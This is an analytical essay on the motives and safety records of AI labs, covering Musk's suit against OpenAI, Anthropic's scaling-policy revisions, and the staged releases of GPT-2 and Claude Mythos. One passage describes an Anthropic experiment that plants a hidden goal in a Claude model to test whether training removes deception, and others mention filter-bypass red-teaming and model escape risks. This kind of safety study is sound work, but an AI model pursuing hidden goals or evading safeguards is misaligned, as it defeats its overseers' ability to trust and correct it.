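Musk set up xAI in March 2023, the same month as the pause letter. The signatories asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week before the letter's date. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and governments to impose it if the labs refused. No major lab publicly agreed. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5.

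Musk wrote on Twitter at the time that the leading developers would not heed the warning, but that at least somebody had given it. When he presented xAI that July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligent AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. Altman had made the same argument about Google in 2015, and Musk was now making it about OpenAI. Musk wanted to build an AI that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because he thought it would find humanity interesting and want to keep it. But an AI could be curious about people without treating them well, just as scientists are curious about the mice they experiment on.

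Critics read the letter as an attempt to hold OpenAI back while Musk hired researchers and bought chips, and the timing fits that reading. xAI announced its first model, Grok, in November 2023, and the company's own published results showed that it was weaker than GPT-4. A six-month pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 would not have forbidden any of xAI's work that year, but OpenAI would have given up half a year of its lead. Musk therefore sacrificed nothing by signing, and someone who only wanted to catch up would have signed too.

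A sincere person could also have done both things. Someone may favor a treaty disarming every country and still want an army until that treaty exists. Musk would differ from a mere competitor if he ran xAI more cautiously than the labs he criticized and kept supporting limits once they applied to him. The evidence is mixed. In 2024 he backed a California safety bill that would have covered xAI, and in 2026 he endorsed calls for a slowdown. But AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* reports that OpenAI's lawyer questioned him at the trial about his opposition to state AI regulation and about xAI's safety record. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that when asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document describing a model's risks and tests, he replied, "Why would it be a card?" He may have been mocking the lawyer, but xAI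 publishes similar documents, called model cards.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued in a California court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August. He claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly, with Microsoft's help. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear but let the case go to trial. According to her ruling, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Musk claimed that his gifts came with two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. He dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial opened in Oakland on April 27, so the jury did not have to decide whether anyone had deliberately deceived him.

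Musk gave OpenAI $38 million. In his lawsuit, he asked for the removal of Altman and Brockman, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and as much as $134 billion in damages. The damages would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit arm instead of to him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, which counts against simple greed as his motive. But winning would also have crippled the main competitor of xAI, which by then belonged to SpaceX, a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

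Musk repeated his warnings under oath, testifying that AI "could kill us all" (Washington Examiner, *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*). The judge did not want a debate about the dangers of AI and told Musk's lawyers that their client, "despite these risks, is creating a company that is in the exact same space" (Fortune, 2026). The trial therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the warnings are true. Musk argued that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit, but xAI sought one too. When OpenAI's side raised his own companies, he said there was nothing wrong with a for-profit organization, adding, "You just can't steal a charity" (CTV News). That answer is more consistent than his safety argument, but it makes his complaint about broken promises rather than safety.

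Other testimony also suggested that Musk wanted control. Sutskever said that Musk's push for a controlling stake had "felt aggressive", Fortune (2026) reports. Altman testified that Musk wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman had a strong motive to say this, so Sutskever's 2017 email deserves more weight. In 2025, Musk also made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI. He conceded in court that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own, which he called standard practice.

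The defendants also appeared self-interested. Brockman agreed under questioning that he had put no money into OpenAI's for-profit arm and that his stake was worth close to $30 billion, according to Local News Matters. He replied that the company had also created the best-funded nonprofit in history, with shares worth more than $150 billion. The size of his stake is awkward for him because he had admitted in 2017 that the prospect of a return swayed him. Altman's motives are harder to judge, since he told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. The evidence against him concerned honesty more than money. Former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley described doubts about his truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. Sutskever had considered his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the board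 dismissed Altman in November 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In 2015 Altman had relied on a board's consent to keep dangerous technology from release, but OpenAI's board could not sustain its decision to remove him, and he returned five days later after employees protested.

On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Each claim had to rest on harm after its cut-off date, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk had testified that he concluded only in late 2022 that his co-founders were betraying their promise. OpenAI's lawyer argued that he acted only once ChatGPT had taken off. The jurors ruled only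 on the deadline and did not consider the accusations, The Decoder (2026) reports, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI broke a promise or which of the founders was sincere.

Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He normally cannot appeal until the judge has resolved the claims still open in the case, so on May 19 he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on those he had lost. When Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reviewed the case some time after August 10, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported on November 26 only that he had said he would appeal. The open claims mostly concern competition, and on July 1 the judge appointed a mediator to seek a settlement, according to MLex (2026).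 xAI has gone to the Ninth Circuit in a separate suit about trade secrets. In another case, set for trial in Texas on March 15, 2027, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of shutting rival chatbots out of iPhones. Unless an appeals court revives the claims he lost in Oakland, none of these cases will decide whether OpenAI broke its founding promises.

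## Anthropic: competing at the front to change industry practice

All seven founders of Anthropic worked at OpenAI before starting the company in 2021. Amodei had been a leader of OpenAI's GPT-3 project, which led to ChatGPT. The founders told Vox in 2023 that they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start. In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Amodei more bluntly gave distrust and dishonesty as reasons for leaving, according to a summary, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Founders of a rival company have an interest in describing their departure this way, but the two former OpenAI directors who described doubts about Altman's truthfulness lend their account some support.

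Distrust explains why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, but not why they started another frontier lab when they could have joined a university or set up a research nonprofit.

### Why a safety company would train leading models

Anthropic built frontier models partly to do safety research on them. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder, told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models". A Vox reporter watched Kaplan's colleague Evan Hubinger plan one such experiment. Hubinger wanted to build a version of Claude with an open goal, to give helpful and harmless answers, and a hidden goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then apply the usual training method, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, and see whether the hidden goal survived. Kaplan warned that it might disappear.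 Hubinger replied that in that case they could not be sure they had tried hard enough to create a deceptive model.

This experiment involves retraining a model, so someone who can only chat with the model cannot run it. But it does not require the best model. A lab slightly behind the leaders could run it, and so could outside researchers if a leading lab let them retrain its models. The research argument is therefore a stronger case for training large models than for leading the market. The two are hard to separate in practice because large models are expensive. A pitch deck leaked in 2023 showed Anthropic seeking up to $5 billion over two years for models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy".

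The founders also wanted a say in policy. Big Technology (2025) reports that Amodei hoped Anthropic's size would help him influence the industry's direction. That year he argued in the New York Times against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and Nvidia's Huang publicly rebuked him for supporting limits on chip exports to China. Amodei got a hearing because of Anthropic's size, but by early 2026 the company itself acknowledged that talk of safety had made no real progress at the federal level.

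Vox called it "more than a little self-serving" for a company to conclude that it must raise billions to do safety research. The founders answered by pointing to the company's structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives it some legal protection if shareholders sue it for failing to maximize profits. It also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors. The trustees own no Anthropic shares, which removes their financial motive, but at first their main power was to elect and remove directors. The trust would gradually gain the right to elect three of the five. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a 2023 post by an Anthropic employee, doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

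### How the Race to the Top is supposed to work

The most ambitious reason for founding Anthropic was to change how other companies behave. Amodei's "Race to the Top" has four steps:

1. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and tells the public about it.
2. Some recruits and customers choose Anthropic because of the practice.
3. Rivals find out why they lost them.
4. Rivals adopt the practice so that they lose fewer.

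If Anthropic can change industry practice by competing at the front, it can lower the danger even if another company builds the most powerful AI first. This is a stronger argument than the one for founding OpenAI, which depended on the careful lab building it first.

Amodei tries to speed up the third step by asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. He says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of a practice like this, and that the messages work "almost without fail" once a few recruits have passed them on. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because no one directs it. But he calls the practice "X" and does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check his account. Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic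 may cite X because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give the rival a false impression of how much X matters to recruits.

There is better evidence that customers reward some safety work. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) notes that many of the steps Anthropic took against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which businesses value. That gives rivals a reason to take the same steps, but they would have that reason even without Anthropic's example.

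The mechanism should spread cheap practices much better than expensive ones. Suppose a safeguard costs a rival $50 million a year, but without it the rival would lose ten researchers who cost $10 million each to replace. Copying the safeguard saves $50 million. A six-month pause might cost the same company several billion dollars in sales, more than it could plausibly recover through easier hiring.

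### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The best test of the Race to the Top is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It tied safeguards to what a model could do, using "AI Safety Levels" loosely based on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs that it could copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

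Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning while a model was slightly below the next level. If a model triggered a warning and the next level's safeguards against theft and escape were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If the investigation confirmed that the model was close to the next level, training could not resume until those safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic had to lock down access to it at once and consider deleting it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

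Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its language models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. In an emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, Anthropic might loosen the rules substantially after consulting governments. Otherwise, the duty to pause did not depend on what anyone else did. However, the board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, so the promise held only as long as the company chose to keep it.

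### Which rivals followed

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both link safeguards to measured capabilities. In a post explaining the latest revision of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) counts both frameworks as a success for that policy and says some companies have also built filters similar to its own to block bioweapons requests.

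Anthropic's rivals gave it less credit. OpenAI explained in October 2023 why it preferred the name "risk-informed development policy" to "responsible scaling policy", so it clearly knew of the idea. Google DeepMind said that a broader conversation about "responsible capability scaling", the British government's term, had informed its framework. The government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic did not invent the approach alone. It thanked ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and said its commitments followed the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing.

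The labs may therefore have been responding to the same outside pressure, as Dubach suggests in *Two Anthropics*. He concludes that the Race to the Top is harder to disprove than it looks. The dates fit Anthropic's account, and a published example probably made it easier for safety staff elsewhere to argue for something similar. But Amodei's mechanism requires that the labs acted because they were losing recruits or customers, and there is no public evidence that either did.

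The policy may have had a more lasting effect through legislation, since a legal duty remains even if recruits lose interest. California, New York and the European Union now expect developers of the most capable models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says company policies like its own helped inform these rules. But a duty to publish a plan can be easy to meet. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained in October 2026 that Anthropic had been the first company to write a second, weaker framework alongside its main policy, with nothing binding on models it uses only internally. Mowshowitz reproduced the complaint in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and said elsewhere that Anthropic wrote the second framework for the California law.

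### The 2026 revision

At first Anthropic mostly kept to its policy. The policy's version history records that Anthropic found a few small lapses in 2024, including a round of tests that finished three days late. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests to six months. In May 2025, it activated the level 3 safeguards and narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic says it met level 3 at a reasonable cost, so meeting it did not test whether the company would accept a long and expensive pause.

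Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and removed the unconditional promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, in which case Anthropic must match them before it goes ahead. It has not promised to delay if competitors are close behind and lack strong safeguards.

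Anthropic gave three main reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, models passed the quick tests, but slower laboratory studies were inconclusive and took so long that stronger models existed by the time they ended. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. And some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organization RAND had judged the strongest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible". Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

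The argument is that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This may be true, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it wrote that rivals' dangerous models were no excuse. Anthropic also said that the situation had not yet arisen. It dropped the promise because it expected it to become hard to keep, which is when such a promise is most useful as evidence of sincerity.

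Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had spent about a year pushing for it and thought some of the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work. He conceded that people could easily have believed the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on another copy of the post wrote that Anthropic employees had never said the policy depended on other companies adopting one like it, and that the original could have said so if that had been the intention. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on in important decisions, but in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he credited it for admitting the change openly instead of quietly breaking the commitments later.

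OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's change therefore brought it closer to OpenAI's position on the most demanding part of the policy.

The new policy does add some outside scrutiny. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outsiders must review any report that covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research and that leaves out important information. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals already pose, the board and the trust must both approve. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also sets itself public, nonbinding safety goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*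 (2026), it met one of them almost three months early by completing an automated system for finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons requests.

### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

In a March 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude more widely only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This was not a promise never to take the lead, though some people in AI safety understood it as one. A year after the statement, Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised that its largest version beat competing models on most common tests. By autumn 2026, according to Calvin's list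 of complaints, Anthropic was saying that "you can't do safety from second place". That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's November essay, where he writes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading.

METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought the speedup was probably mostly due to AI helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, agreed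 with many of the findings. He defended leaving out the details of what drove the speedup on the grounds that they were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on its observations of current ones. In 2023 Anthropic had guessed that a model able to greatly boost AI research would belong at level 4, where the company would have had to pause if safeguards were missing. Version 3.0 instead commits the company to better security, monitoring of its own AI development, tests of its models' behavior and a risk report that outsiders review. It requires a pause only in the two situations that depend on competitors.

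The Future of Life Institute published a statement on November 18 condemning Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems with little or no human help. Its signatories included a co-founder of xAI. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about uncontrollable systems in public while privately telling potential investors that recursive self-improvement was their competitive advantage. Outsiders cannot check what Anthropic said to investors, but they can now see that the company is moving faster.

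None of this shows how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was still holding Claude back, so one company's restraint clearly did not prevent the race. But a strong competitor also gives the others a reason to hurry, as Amodei concedes. He defends the strategy by pointing to what Anthropic has given up. His examples, in answer to Calvin, included its support for California's safety law, very aggressive filtering of biology requests, the delay of Mythos, a clash with the US Department of War, its refusal to sell to companies based in China and a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these were substantial sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*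 reports that in November Anthropic also added a six-week delay to its development of new models, which its policy allows but does not require.

### A low standard, or a company with little choice

Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that the standard Anthropic wants others to copy is "still woefully inadequate". If so, the company draws its rivals into a faster race while spreading safeguards that will not work on the most dangerous systems. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this without arguing for it. They disagree about the Race to the Top largely because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Whether spreading existing methods is worth some extra speed depends on whether those methods can be improved enough to work on much more capable systems.

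AI forecaster Peter Wildeford proposed a test that can be applied without settling this question. In his view, which Mowshowitz cites, Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company falls short of its own recommendations for the industry while it is in the lead.

Other observers think Anthropic means what it says but has limited freedom to act on it. A magazine profile reposted on Readwise notes that the investors who had given the company $14 billion did not want it to lose to OpenAI or Meta. Amodei acknowledged in the profile that "you can't really fight the market head-on," but he still hoped to lead the industry by example.

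Amodei's essays and interviews support this reading. The illness that killed his father in 2006 went from 50% fatal to 95% curable within four years, which gives him a personal reason to want powerful AI soon, as well as a reason to want it safe. He told Big Technology that he gets really angry when people call him a "doomer" who wants to slow things down. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long warning about weapons, loss of control, unemployment and concentrated power. Kahn called it as much a marketing message as a call to action because its remedies suited Anthropic's brand, but he did not think Amodei was insincere. Amodei also disclosed in it that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they do, the desire for wealth is a weaker explanation for why they build AI, though the pledge does not reduce the power they gain from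 running the company.

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that competition would make it increasingly hard to focus on keeping AI systems under control, and that "the only solution is legislation". Lockwood quotes the passage in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. Amodei was conceding that Anthropic's example would not be enough. That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

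## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos: models held back after warnings

In 2019, OpenAI said its finished model GPT-2 could do serious harm and kept it from the public for a while. Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Both companies used a staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users, or publishes weaker versions of it, before releasing it generally. Amodei and Jack Clark helped write OpenAI's announcement about GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic.

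### How OpenAI released GPT-2

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would publish only a much smaller version, with 117 million parameters. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse automatically.

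OpenAI expected the delay alone to achieve little. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that fewer groups would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss what to publish. It released a version with 345 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model followed on November 5, almost nine months after the announcement (Synced, 2019).

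Most of what OpenAI learned in the meantime was worrying. In August, it reported that in a study by Cornell researchers, 72% of one group of readers found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen some of the samples. OpenAI thought a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but the best methods were only 90% to 95% accurate. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their ideology.

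OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly because readers found its text hardly more credible than text from the August version, which was already available. They rated the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. A weakness of staged release is that if each version is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a company can justify every step without ever deciding whether the total increase is acceptable.

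OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean that the delay worked, that there was little to prevent, or that nobody noticed the misuse. Other developers had meanwhile released larger models, so holding back GPT-2 any longer would have done little to prevent misuse. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule mainly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

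### The publicity charge in 2019

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, called the results "interesting but not surprising", according to TechTalks' *Why OpenAI’s fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019). In an essay linked by Zeus News, he wrote that any of dozens of labs could have produced something similar within a month or two, so hiding the model would achieve little. He also said that Anima Anandkumar, another researcher, had accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Lipton thought both sides might be partly right, because OpenAI's staff often spoke of their fear of misuse and may have been alarmed by the fake articles, but the company also had a history of drawing outsized attention to immature work.

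OpenAI coordinated the press coverage by emailing details to selected journalists who agreed not to publish before a set time, according to The Next Web. This is normal practice for a product launch, but it meant that stories about an AI too dangerous to release all appeared on the same day. OpenAI's announcement ended its discussion of the dangers with an invitation to apply for jobs, and the company created its for-profit arm a month later. OpenAI had no GPT-2 product to sell, so even a lab that only wanted attention could have delayed the release without losing sales.

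Later events support parts of both accounts. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, which suggests Lipton was right about how ordinary the model was. But none had published a model of that size, so OpenAI had gained some of the time it wanted. OpenAI also gave the full model away in November, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted to keep a commercial secret.

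GPT-2's abilities look very modest now. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects only about half of its samples were reasonable. In 2026, the payments company Stripe reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had updated a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. But OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected its concerns to grow with later models, so GPT-2's weakness does not show that the general worry was foolish.

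### What Mythos could do and who could use it

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, according to the model's system card, which joanv quotes in a forum post. Anthropic's weaker scaling policy took effect the same day, and joanv wanted the company to explain the coincidence.

Anthropic publicly announced the model on April 7. *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Mythos could also combine several flaws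 in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine.

Anthropic did not plan to release Claude Mythos to the general public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. These organizations were meant to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced.

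These restrictions failed at least once. An unauthorized group got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to the blog Tech Trenches.

Within weeks, the public had access to a model with comparable abilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had called Mythos a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The institute then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it about as capable. Willison (2026) noted on April 30 that, unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos, to complete a long simulated attack on a company network, though nobody was defending the network. Two weeks later, a newer version of Mythos moved ahead again. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude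 Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that it completed that simulation in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Eighteen days later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had changed course. But most of the dangerous ability remained restricted. According to Anthropic, separate AI systems watch for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat these safeguards for rewards and found no universal method, although the AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Only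 approved defenders could use Mythos 5, the same model with the hacking safeguards lifted.

### What the delay cost

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." If so, Anthropic sacrificed much more than OpenAI did in 2019. It had a product it could have sold, and customers who choose a rival's model may not come back.

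The estimate depends on when Anthropic would otherwise have released the model. Fable 5 came out 105 days after the first internal use and only 63 days after the announcement. A developer always needs some time to test a new model and prepare it for customers. If that normally takes six weeks, Anthropic delayed the release by about nine weeks. A lead of several months is also hard to reconcile, at least in cybersecurity, with the tests of GPT-5.5, which was on general sale 65 days after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos.

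The cost of withholding Mythos also depends on computing capacity. Suppose Anthropic's processors are all busy and earn $1 billion a month running older models, and that they would earn $1.2 billion running Mythos. Withholding Mythos then costs $200 million a month. If Anthropic had enough idle processors to run Mythos without displacing the older models, withholding it would cost the full $1.2 billion. There are signs that capacity was short. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Mythos 5 did in June. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in its subscription plans for only two weeks, and said it would restore the model when there was enough capacity.

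A shortage of processors could explain why Anthropic served few customers, but not why it chose those customers. A company that only wanted to ration processors could have raised the price and sold to the highest bidders, whatever they planned to do with the model. Anthropic instead offered free credits for defensive work and built safeguards that it admits sometimes block harmless requests. But the partners were also among the world's biggest buyers of AI, and the credits gave them a free trial. Anthropic's fast growth also made it easier to do without Mythos sales. Its annualized revenue rose from $19 billion at the end of February to $30 billion in early April.

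### Whether defenders used the time

If the delay was worthwhile, defenders should have fixed many flaws before attackers could find them with a similar model. The partners' results are the best evidence that they did. In its May update, Anthropic said that about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners had fixed.

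Public records also show that 21 major software organizations published over three and a half times as many serious flaws in June as in the busiest month before the Mythos announcement, according to the research group Epoch AI. The group warns that part of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for flaws. The published flaws were also not necessarily found by Mythos.

Progress on open-source software was much slower. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain these projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to company figures quoted by the security site Openwall (2026). By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes, about one in eight. Its models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws in total, but outside experts had not reviewed most of them.

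Anthropic said in May that some fixes were still on their way and that it had probably missed others. More seriously, it admitted that maintainers could not keep up with its reports of flaws and that some had asked it to slow down. Over three weeks in the same period, business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. They were repairing their own code, which is faster than sending reports to volunteers. A shortage of people to make repairs limited the benefit more than a shortage of powerful models did, so a longer delay would have helped only if maintainers had used the extra time or received more help.

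Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's records after five months. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes but its detailed ledger only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. Garrity also recalled that the developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had received five reports from Mythos and confirmed only one as a real vulnerability. He still considers AI extremely useful for finding flaws. His figures suggest that Anthropic's largest totals overstate the danger the model uncovered, but not that it uncovered little.

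### Alarm as advertising

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus accused Amodei and Clark of repeating what they did at OpenAI in 2019, which he summed up as "Scare, hype, release." He noted that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it called Mythos too dangerous to release, and that Anthropic found the model safe enough to sell just as companies began to limit their AI spending. The timing also fits Anthropic's plans to go public. Tech Trenches dates Anthropic's confidential filing to list its shares to June 1, eight days before the release of Fable 5, but admits that nobody can prove the company timed its warnings.

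In June the security expert Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details people needed to check its claims. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold some of them, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. It concedes that public models can find many flaws, but says that Mythos finds subtler ones and is better at exploiting them. The British tests support Anthropic on Mythos's ability to carry out attacks, but they did not measure how many unknown flaws a model could find in real software.

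The skeptics' best evidence is that GPT-5.5 caused little alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their point that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. If two models are similarly dangerous and only one causes a panic, how their developers presented them must explain part of the difference. But this does not show whether Anthropic was too dramatic or OpenAI too relaxed.

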